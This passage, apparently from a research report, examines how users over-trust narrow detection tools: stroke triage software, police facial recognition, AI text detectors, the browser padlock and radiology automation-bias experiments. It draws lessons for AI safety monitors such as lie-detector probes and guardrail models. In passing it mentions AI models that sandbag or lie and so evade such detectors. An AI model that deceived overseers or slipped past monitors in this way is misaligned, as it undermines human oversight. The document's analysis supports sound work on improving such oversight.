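Roughly two dozen off-label patients and two on-label patients had early scaffold clots, so a few more or fewer cases would change the difference between the groups a lot. The off-label patients were also sicker at the start. More of them had disease in three heart arteries (28.4% against 22.4%), and among those who arrived as emergencies, more had the most severe type of heart attack. Every on-label patient had also received both recommended balloon steps, because missing either one counted as off-label use. Harder cases, sicker patients and poorer technique could each have raised the off-label clot rate.

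On-label use did not guarantee a good result. In pooled trials with more than five years of follow-up, 2.5% of patients with the scaffold had clots, compared with 0.8% of those with a standard drug-coated metal stent. The manufacturer had stopped selling the scaffold by 2017.

The valve comparison has a clearer mechanism. Peng and colleagues studied aortic regurgitation, in which the heart's main outflow valve leaks backwards. Makers designed the off-label devices for narrowed valves, where hard calcium deposits help hold a replacement in place. Leaking valves usually lack those deposits, and the on-label devices instead have clasps that grip the valve's own flaps. The on-label devices shifted out of position in 2% of cases, compared with 7% and 10% for the two types of off-label device. Probes that fail on unfamiliar lies may similarly rely on a feature that those lies lack.

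The death rates are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues pooled groups of patients from separate studies, so hospitals, patients and surgical methods differed along with the devices. Many of the on-label operations reached the valve through the tip of the heart, while most of the others used an artery in the leg. The gap between death rates of 6% and 10% at one year could be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the devices are equally safe.

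### Deliberate departures and mistaken ones

Surgeons who put adult valves in children usually have little choice. Wunnava and colleagues call the practice standard. They say few alternatives are approved because trials are difficult when few children need each kind of valve, and because manufacturers expect few sales. Of the 186 brands of valve in their data, the FDA had approved eight for children. According to Zapotoczny and colleagues, the other options for pediatric doctors are older, less effective devices, or drugs and procedures that don't involve a device.

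Team-NB tries to separate this kind of use from misuse. It describes use for an unmet medical need as occasional and unsystematic, unlike the systematic off-label use that makers should try to reduce. The valve figures don't fit that division, because thousands of operations across a country are systematic in the ordinary sense and still meet a need that approved products do not.

Unlike these surgeons, who probably know that the FDA approved the valve for adults, a doctor who takes an unflagged scan as normal may not know that the software only sorts a queue. The doctor also has an obvious alternative, which is to have a radiologist read the scan without relying on the absence of a flag.

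Valve failures are also often easier to notice than a detection tool's misses. If a valve slips or leaks, the surgical team can often see it on a scan during or soon after the operation, and can learn from it. A missed blockage may be discovered only when the patient gets worse, and a lie that both a probe and its user miss may never be discovered. Registries can count off-label valves because hospitals record every implant, but there is no comparable record of reviewers skimming outputs because a detector cleared them.

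The valve and scaffold figures therefore don't show how often people misunderstand detectors. They are better evidence that a label alone does not keep users within its limits when they have good reasons to exceed them. AI developers will sometimes have such reasons. For example, a team worried about sandbagging might have only a general lie detector available. Using it could be sensible if the team knew how poorly such detectors transfer and tested it first, and the team would then be like the surgeon. If the team assumed that the detector covered every kind of deception, it would be making the doctor's mistake, and better information about scope could help.

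### Limits built into the product

At the MHRA's workshop on 5 February 2026, delegates from industry, medicine, regulation and academia discussed medical products built on large language models. They concluded that simple disclaimers did not protect well enough against off-label use. This was their professional opinion, and nobody at the workshop measured how users respond to a disclaimer. The MHRA states that the workshop report is not its policy.

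Delegates discussed disclaimers when considering whether a product should count as a medical device and how to stop people using a regulated product outside its purpose. On the first question, they thought that if a chatbot tells a user "You have this disease", its maker should not escape regulation by adding that the answer is no substitute for a doctor's advice. The decision should depend on what the product does and the risk it creates. On the second, they wanted makers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses, switching off diagnostic answers in tools not meant for clinical use, or directing users to a professional when they enter something high-risk.

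The developer of a guardrail model could similarly make it reject agent logs if nobody had tested it on them. This would prevent one kind of use outside the validated scope, but a user could still give the guardrail an ordinary conversation and conclude too much from the answer "safe".

Delegates also advised against names such as "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools, and wanted the MHRA to explain to the public that a device's class does not indicate its quality. They proposed a way to report devices being used outside their intended purpose, perhaps modelled on the reporting of security vulnerabilities. They also worried about a "reliance bias paradox" with TORTUS, in which clinicians who find the drafted notes accurate gradually stop checking them, even though that checking is one of the product's safeguards.

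Delegates also thought strict limits could drive patients away. If a regulated health product refuses too many questions, patients may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that answers them without those limits. Delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether, but a maker of regulated products cannot make that happen.

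## Cases in which a narrow tool was treated as a general check

There is no register of how people rely on detectors, so the evidence comes from regulators' letters, lawsuits, surveys and news investigations. Four examples have enough of a public record to examine: stroke triage software, police facial recognition, detectors of AI-written text, and the padlock icon in web browsers.

### Stroke triage software

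Viz.ai tested its stroke tool, now called Viz LVO, on how accurately it flagged blocked arteries and how much sooner specialists learned of them. The later label, as Innolitics records it, keeps the warning against relying on the tool for diagnosis and also includes an instruction to doctors not to use it in place of a full patient evaluation.

The software spread quickly. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying for this kind of tool under a 2020 decision, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*. Fierce Biotech reported that by April 2022 more than 1,000 hospitals were using Viz.ai's platform, which includes several other tools.

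The FDA sent its letter about the tools' intended use that same month. The letter did not include the number of hospitals involved or what their doctors had done, so there is little public evidence of misuse.

The letter's warning that a product may not cover every artery proved important. Kunst et al. (2023) evaluated how two products performed in practice, each at a different hospital, on consecutive emergency stroke scans. They calculated sensitivity first for the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1), where these tools work best. They then added the second segment (M2), and finally the other large arteries near the base of the brain.

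| Sensitivity | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own figure | 97% | 87.8% |
| Internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| With M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All large arteries near the base of the brain | 59.9% | 59.4% |

The maker's figures for the product at hospital B match those for Viz.ai's tool. On the carotid and M1 arteries, the product did slightly better than its maker had reported. A doctor there who assumed it covered every large artery would have expected it to miss about one blockage in ten, but it missed four in ten. The doctor could not have learned of the mistake from the maker's instructions, which gave the 87.8% figure without specifying the arteries.

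The software produced no result for 79 of 704 scans at hospital A and 20 of 642 at hospital B. A doctor who waits for an alert may not be able to tell a scan that the software cleared from one that it failed to analyse. The true sensitivity could also be lower than the figure in the table, because Kunst et al. took the original radiology report as correct. A blockage that the radiologist also missed would have counted as a clear scan.

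The weakness on smaller branches has persisted. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review from June 2026, cites an evaluation at several centres that found a sensitivity of 69.2% for M2 blockages, compared with more than 87.3% for M1. Patients with blockages further along the arteries may still benefit from a procedure to remove the clot, so these misses can affect their treatment.

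The FDA warned of possible injury and death but described no patient who was harmed. Injury reports for medical AI are scarce in general. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 36 of 691 devices had any reported adverse event. That could mean the devices are mostly safe, or that hospitals seldom connect a late diagnosis with software that raised no alert. Even if a hospital made the connection, it would be hard to show that the doctor would have found the blockage sooner without the tool.

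Few publicly visible changes followed. The FDA said it was working with manufacturers to make sure doctors understood the tools' purpose and design. In July 2023 it added the study by Kunst et al. to the letter but did not change its recommendations.

### Police facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to identify strangers in photographs. The software compares a photograph with a database, often of arrest photos, and returns the most similar faces. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests on clear photos. But an expert the newspaper interviewed said nobody had independently tested it as police normally use it, on poor surveillance images with an officer choosing from a list of candidates. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men.

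Police rules usually describe a facial recognition match as a lead for investigators to follow up. The St. Louis policy warned officers that results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Some suppliers give similar warnings. Clearview AI states that its results are inadmissible in court, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. It also prints a disclaimer about reliable identification on its search results, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*.

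The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition and obtained arrest records from 40 of them. For 17 of the 40, it could not tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

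In St. Louis, a facial recognition lead became an accusation against Christopher Gatlin. After two men beat a security guard on a train platform, a transit detective ran a blurry image of one attacker through facial recognition software. A hood and a surgical mask partly hid the man's face, and the software's manual called for a high-quality image. The software returned several candidates, including Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the scene. Officers then showed his photo, among others, to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. The guard first put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but an officer kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin.

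Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. When Gatlin's lawyer questioned the detective in court, the detective said he did not think the method used to identify Gatlin was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

The software had already selected Gatlin for his resemblance to the attacker, so the photo lineup was not the independent check it appeared to be. A witness who compares a lookalike with people chosen less carefully is likely to pick the lookalike, whether or not he is guilty. This is the correlation problem from the worked example, in which the same cases are difficult for both a reviewer and a detector. It also affects an officer who compares the two photographs by eye. Yu and Wessler, writing for the American Civil Liberties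 Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, link at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups that followed a facial recognition result.

Police also skipped simple checks that could have cleared people. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of the eight wrongful arrests The Washington Post examined, and failed to collect key evidence in five. In New Jersey, fingerprints and DNA from the scene pointed to someone other than the man police arrested.

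By April 2026, the ACLU had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. Its list omits Jason Vernau, whom The Washington Post includes. The software correctly identified Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. The list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Adding both men brings the total to 16. The true number is probably higher, since most states do not explicitly require police to disclose that they used the technology.

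Warnings about a search result can also get lost as it passes between people. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds committed in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the match came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her, and they could hardly apply a rule about facial recognition without knowing that anyone had used it.

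Judges may not hear about the software either. In the Clearview case, Cleveland police got a search warrant without telling the judge that they were relying on facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. In Osorio's lawsuit, a federal judge found "good reason" to believe a court would have refused the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified his suspect. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let the case continue in November and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing.

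### What Detroit changed

Three of the early wrongful arrests involving facial recognition happened in Detroit, which has since adopted some of the strictest rules in the United States. The city had no policy on facial recognition when its police ran the search that led them to Robert Williams, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. A state examiner picked Williams out of hundreds of candidates, and a shop employee who had not witnessed the theft then chose him from a set of photos.

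The city's police board approved a first policy in 2019. BridgeDetroit reports that it required a supervisor to approve each match, barred officers from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest, and set penalties for misconduct that could include dismissal. The policy was in force in February 2023, but its rule against relying on a match alone did not prevent Detroit police from arresting Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

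The June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit went further by specifying that a lineup identification is not enough to corroborate a facial recognition match. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) requires officers in such a case to have further reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data, before they seek an arrest warrant. It also bars them from holding a lineup until they have an independent reason to suspect the person.

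The settlement also requires the report that an investigator receives with a match to include a warning, partly in capital letters, that the result is not a positive identification. The report must state that any result will be false if the culprit's photo is not in the database. It must also list the flaws in the probe image, such as poor light or a partly hidden face, and give the number of other photos of the same candidate that were in the database. If the software searched five photos of a man and returned only one, the four that did not match are a reason to doubt the match.

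Other parts of the settlement don't depend on the investigator reading the warning:

- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead before the investigator receives it.
- Two supervisors must approve any request for an arrest warrant, according to ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).
- The investigator must attach the report to the warrant request, so the warning and the image's flaws also reach the judge.
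- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, and an officer who misuses the system still faces dismissal.

Detroit police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. BridgeDetroit puts the 2025 figure at 91% below the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits its new rules, which the board approved at the end of May 2024 and police put into practice that August. But some of the fall must have come before the approval, because at the 2023 rate police would have run about 40 searches by the end of May, and they ran only 28 in the whole year. Lawsuits and bad publicity may have already made officers cautious.

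It is also unclear whether officers now handle matches better or just request fewer searches. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records one lead from the nine searches and no policy breaches up to 28 December, but this is the department's own count. The ACLU lists no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's, though so few searches leave little opportunity for one. The department has no figures on how many searches led to arrests. It has completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

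### AI text detectors in education

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a language model produced a passage, and their makers test them on samples of known origin. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text in its test and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company warned users not to use it as their main basis for decisions, and withdrew it six months later because its accuracy was low.

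Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023. The company claimed that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents, counting only those it rated as more than 20% AI-written. In its guidance, Turnitin says that the tool may misidentify both human and AI text and should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not establish misconduct, because some courses allow students to use AI for editing or translation. A teacher also has to know what the student did and what the rules permitted. Error rates may also differ between groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them. Turnitin's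 product was not among the seven, so the result does not contradict the company's own figure, but it shows how much a false-alarm rate can depend on who is writing.

Teachers took up AI detectors quickly. In *Up in the Air* (2024), a survey of US schoolteachers by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 68% said they regularly used one. That figure doesn't measure how many of them treated a flag as proof. A teacher who uses a flag as a reason to talk to a student is following the makers' advice.

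Australian Catholic University is a clearer case. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. Staff had used Turnitin's detector to raise suspicions, and some students then had to show that they had written their work themselves, for instance by handing over notes and search histories. One nursing student waited about six months for the university to clear her while applying for graduate jobs.

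The university dismissed about a quarter of the allegations. This share does not measure the detector's error rate, because staff could have had other grounds for an allegation, and a student who could not prove their innocence was not necessarily guilty. The university said that the ABC's figures were substantially overstated and that it dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. An accusation can take up months of a student's time even if the university later drops it. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

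Vanderbilt University in the United States had switched off the same tool in August 2023. It reasoned that students had submitted 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers that year. Even a rate this low can lead to hundreds of false accusations if staff act on every flag.

### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of a site that used HTTPS. Before showing it, the browser checks the site's digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the domain in the address bar, then encrypts the traffic so that others on the network cannot read or alter it. The browser does not check whether the domain's owner is honest. A criminal who registers an address resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and victims who enter their passwords there send them to the criminal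 over an encrypted connection.

A browser's padlock icon shows that the connection to a site is encrypted. This was more informative when few sites used encryption, but many people took the icon to mean that the site was trustworthy. According to *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google's Chrome team redesigned the icon in 2016 after finding that many users misunderstood it, but in the team's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood its precise meaning.

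In 2019, the FBI warned the public that criminals were using the browser padlock to make fake sites look safe, and told people not to trust a site just because it displayed one. By 2023, according to Google, nearly all phishing sites (fake sites built to steal passwords and other details) used HTTPS and so displayed the same padlock as a real bank's site.

Google called the misunderstanding harmful but did not estimate how many people lost money because of it. Some victims may never have looked at the padlock. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do online banking tasks and removed the signs of an encrypted connection. No participant withheld their password. People can misunderstand an icon when asked about it and still pay it little attention when they log in, so the 11% figure is better evidence of confusion than of harm.

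In September 2023, Google replaced the padlock in desktop Chrome with an icon of two sliders, a common symbol for settings. The padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted, but people had also taken it as reassurance about problems the browser cannot detect. Google chose the sliders partly because they do not suggest that a site is trustworthy. Encryption had also become normal by then, so marking it gave users little information. Chrome kept its "not secure" label for unencrypted connections, which it can detect. A developer of a guardrail model could similarly display "no prompt injection found" instead of "safe", or display nothing.

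### Users who missed the limit and users who went ahead

The padlock is the clearest case in which people had not seen the limit. The icon carried no explanation, and few people read a browser's documentation before shopping online. The stroke software may be another such case, since the FDA said it was concerned that doctors did not know the intended use. But the agency published no interviews or survey results, so some doctors may have known the limit and relied on the software anyway.

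Police more often had access to the stated limit. St. Louis, Detroit and Florence all already had written rules against relying on a facial recognition match alone when their officers made wrongful arrests. In Reno, Nevada, an officer acknowledged in testimony that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He testified more than two years after the arrest, so this does not prove that he had the rule in mind at the time. The search for Robert Williams, which predated Detroit's policy, and the arrest of Kimberlee Williams are more consistent with police not knowing the limit.

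Some officers may have thought they were following the rule that a result must not be the "sole basis" for a decision. Several departments told The Washington Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. On that view, an officer who looks at a match and agrees with it has corroborated it. The rule allows this because almost any second impression can count as another basis. Turnitin's wording has the same gap, since a lecturer who sees a high score and then finds the essay suspiciously fluent could cite two grounds for the accusation. Detroit's later rules close much of the gap by excluding lineups and requiring evidence from outside the comparison of faces.

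The right remedy depends on which mistake users are making. Clearer wording could help a doctor who does not know which arteries the software covers. It would do less for a detective who has read the warning and has no other suspect. In that case, a supervisor's veto or a judge who knows the source of the match may be more useful. Detroit's settlement combined several measures, including limits on lineups, a written warning and supervisors' approval of warrant requests, so it is impossible to tell from the fall in searches which of them mattered.

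These cases can't show how often people over-rely on narrow tools. Reporters and lawyers find the cases that went wrong, while a doctor who correctly ignores a clear result leaves no record. The Washington Post found that 15 of 23 police departments had each made at least one arrest without independent evidence, but that does not mean 65% of arrests lacked it. The newspaper could also examine only departments that kept and released detailed records, and these may differ from the rest. The 16 known wrongful arrests can't be converted into a rate either, because nobody knows how many searches US police have run.

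The padlock and the unflagged brain scan resemble an all-clear from an AI safety tool more closely than the police and university cases do, because people were too reassured by them. Police and universities read too much into a flag, which is a commission error, and their mistakes came to light because innocent people protested and could sometimes produce an alibi or their notes. Harm from false reassurance is harder to trace to the tool, and when a lie detector misses a model's lie, there may be nobody who knows enough to complain.

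## Experiments on what people overlook when a tool is checking

Unlike most hospitals, researchers running an experiment know what every image contains, so they can count what people miss. In the experiments most relevant to narrow tools, researchers give readers help with one kind of abnormality and count how many of the other kinds they find. Few researchers have done this. Most have measured, as Skitka and Lyell did, how people respond when a tool gets its own target wrong.

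### Help with one finding and the effect on others

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. They call this satisfaction of search, on the theory that the first find satisfies them and they stop searching too early. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) tested whether software that marks suspicious spots could prevent this. Sixteen observers read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated lung nodule added and once without. About half of the X-rays also showed another abnormality. The simulated software marked every added nodule and made no false marks.

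Readers' AUROC for the other abnormalities was 0.68 without the added nodule and 0.65 with it. If readers' suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width and readers wrongly report an abnormality in 20% of normal cases, this is a fall in sensitivity from about 43% to 38%.

The marks did not necessarily cause this drop. Every added nodule came with a mark, so comparing X-rays with and without nodules can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the nodules. The team therefore compared the results with those of an earlier experiment, in which the nodules had no marks. Accuracy on the other abnormalities had dropped there too, and the two drops did not differ significantly (P = 0.52). The marks led readers to report more nodules (49 against 43) but did not prevent the drop in accuracy. There is no good evidence that the marks made the drop worse, but a comparison between two experiments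 of this size is too imprecise to rule out a small harm.

Another result hints at harm. Readers who saw the marks seemed to demand stronger evidence before reporting an abnormality than readers in the earlier work did, though the difference fell just short of conventional significance (P = 0.052). AUROC does not measure this kind of change, which affects how many abnormalities readers report. In the bell-curve example, if readers became strict enough to halve their false alarms from 20% to 10%, their sensitivity at an AUROC of 0.65 would fall from 38% to 23%, a much larger loss than the one that came with the nodule. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the stricter threshold may mean readers searched less for other abnormalities. This is a guess, because readers can also become stricter without searching less.

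Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013) made the missing comparison in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* and got a more reassuring result. Fifteen radiologists in training read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which showed subtle nodules. Some scans also showed other abnormalities. The readers later reread the scans with other abnormalities, this time with simulated marks on the nodules. With the marks, they found nodules faster and much more accurately, and did no worse on the other abnormalities. Because the marked session came later, practice may have hidden a small loss.

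In another session, the same readers saw only scans without the added abnormalities. Their accuracy on nodules improved substantially without any marks, so it depended heavily on the task they thought they were doing. Schartz and colleagues point out that nodule detection in the general task had been so poor that a second abnormality may not have been able to reduce it much further. This could explain why the study found no satisfaction of search.

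People doing a narrow task can also miss what lies outside it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and 83% of them failed to notice an image of a gorilla inserted in the scans. The experiment involved no software, but a detector could have a similar effect if it leads users to treat a general review as a check for one thing, even if its marks don't distract them.

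No one appears to have repeated either of the Iowa team's designs with a modern AI tool. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) reports a strong satisfaction-of-search effect among readers looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). But the software was also checking for aneurysms, so the result doesn't show whether readers overlook findings outside the software's scope. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) studied three readers of chest X-rays and mainly analysed cases in which the software had correctly marked an abnormality.

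In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera and readers search the video for lesions. According to *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers using AI found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions, compared with 86.4% without it. With AI, they recorded only lesions that the software had flagged. This did little harm within the eight types of lesion that the study counted, because they missed at most 18 lesions. It would matter far more for a disease the software does not recognise, if readers looked at the rest of the video in the same way.

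### Cancers that the software missed

Among experienced professionals, the largest effect of a tool's failure to flag a problem was in the ten breast-screening readers whom Sánchez described. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited them for *Automation bias in action* from the UK's National Health Service, where they had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) unaided. Six weeks later they assessed the same 60 with commercial AI software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The software missed 14 cancers. The median reader found ten of these unaided but only five or six with the software, which is the fall from 71% to 39% reported earlier.

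Eye tracking suggested that the readers searched less with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. That difference amounts to less than one fixation over 25 seconds, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives as the median reading time for a case without prompts. Unless the lost fixations were crucial, readers must also have judged what they saw differently. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding no change in eye movements when the software was right.

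The test differed from ordinary screening in ways that could exaggerate the effect. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and 40 of the 60 women had cancer, compared with about six in a thousand in a large Swedish screening trial. Few readers had much experience with AI. All the unaided readings came first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks, including how readers felt about a test with so many cancers, would look like an effect of the AI.

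The readers' response to false alarms also complicates the explanation. The software had falsely marked areas on 14 normal mammograms. If readers were simply following the software, they should have recalled more of these women for further tests, but they recalled fewer, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software displayed its scores, and low scores may have reassured readers. In an example that AuntMinnie describes, the marks on a normal mammogram had scores of 10% and 35%. Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone the second time round, which would have lowered their sensitivity even without the AI.

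Readers in a laboratory may be unusually suspicious from the start. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared laboratory readings of 758 screening examinations with the original decisions about the same women. Half of the examinations came from women with cancer.

| Who read the examinations | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 34% | 64% | 96% |
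| Study radiologists without AI | 59% | 84% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 46% | 78% | 85% |

In the last two rows, the radiologists' sensitivity was six points lower with AI than without it. But the unaided readers had flagged far more examinations in the laboratory than radiologists had in practice, and AI moved their rate part of the way back toward the rate in practice. Some of the sensitivity that readers lose in these tests is therefore sensitivity they would not have had at work. If the same applies to Taib's readers, who without the software's help recalled 79% of the normal cases it had marked, the loss of sensitivity in practice when the software marks nothing is probably smaller than 32 points.

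### Wrong answers and where experience helps

A tool can also mislead people by giving a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious they look, with suggestions from what they were told was AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

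In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial aneurysm-detection software. The software's results included at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The radiologists first saw five sample cases in which the software was right, and then had to look at its marks before the original images. The table shows results from both experiments, which defined experience differently.

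| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | False alarms in brain scans rated as certainly normal, without AI | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. In the aneurysm study, false alarms did not change the most experienced group's ratings, but they did change those of the least experienced group, which also recommended many more follow-up scans. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that this experiment had no unaided readings, so some of those mammograms may have been hard for anyone. The groups were also small, with three readers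 each in the aneurysm study.

Experience may protect people less well when a tool misses something than when it raises a false alarm. A false alarm points to a spot that an expert can examine and dismiss. The most experienced readers in the aneurysm study dismissed false alarms, but they also read the scans about 23% faster with the software, in 118 seconds on average instead of 154. Many of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they assumed the makers had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. The experiment contained no aneurysms that the software had missed, so that confidence could not have hurt their accuracy. Taib's readers were experienced too, and they did much worse on the cancers that their software overlooked.

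Readers in the aneurysm study also said that having the software encouraged complacency. But very experienced radiologists tended to look more carefully for further aneurysms once they had found one, the reverse of satisfaction of search. Experts who know that a disease often appears in several places have a reason to keep looking. An AI reviewer who finds one sabotaged file might likewise search the rest of the project harder, but would have no such reason to do so after a clear result.

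Unlike the BI-RADS experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* included unaided readings. Participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heat map. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those averages held for any mix of cases, the AI would need to be right only about 26% of the time for participants to benefit overall. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so for them the figure is about 42%.

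A useful detector easily clears that bar on the failures it targets. The bar is much harder to clear on failures outside its scope, because nearly every "nothing found" verdict on a bad case is wrong. An average over all cases would hide this difference, as the total in the worked example hid the rise in uncovered failures.

Explanations do not necessarily make wrong answers easier to catch. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps showing which areas of the image had influenced it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, and the radiologists often followed the altered ratings. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane warns that a heat map does not show why those areas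 mattered and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### Experiments and trials in which AI helped

AI support also improved radiologists' overall accuracy in an eye-tracking experiment on breast screening by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). Twelve radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The researchers found no clear difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time with AI. Overall accuracy could still improve because it took account of how suspicious the radiologists were of each case, not just whether they would recall the woman.

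With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at actual lesions and looked less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers thought a low AI score probably reassured them and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

The radiologists in the two eye-tracking experiments may have behaved in much the same way. Following the software's marks helps them look in the right place, but misdirects them when the software has missed something. The results could therefore differ largely because of how often the software was wrong. Gommers's set contained equal numbers of women with and without cancer, while Taib's team deliberately loaded its set with the software's mistakes. Neither experiment counted abnormalities other than cancer, so it is unknown whether looking less at the rest of the breast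 makes radiologists miss things the software was not built to find.

Large trials give stronger evidence of benefit than either experiment. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). An increase would have suggested that readers were missing more cancers that the software overlooked. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marks polyps raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

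These trials measured the disease the software looks for, which is also where the worked example predicts a benefit even with an inattentive reviewer. Doctors in such a trial could find more cancers but miss more findings of other kinds, and the increase in misses could go unmeasured. There is also some evidence that relying on a tool makes people perform worse when it is absent. In one before-and-after study in Sánchez's review, doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. Other changes over the same period might explain part of that fall.

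Readers do not always defer to software more than to people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how human second readers responded to a first opinion from a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The second reader must respond to an explicit opinion on every case, which may encourage more scrutiny than a tool that stays in the background.

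Pesapane describes an earlier generation of software for marking mammograms, which US clinics adopted widely and insurers paid for. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. Good results for a tool in one set of trials therefore do not establish how people will read images with it elsewhere.

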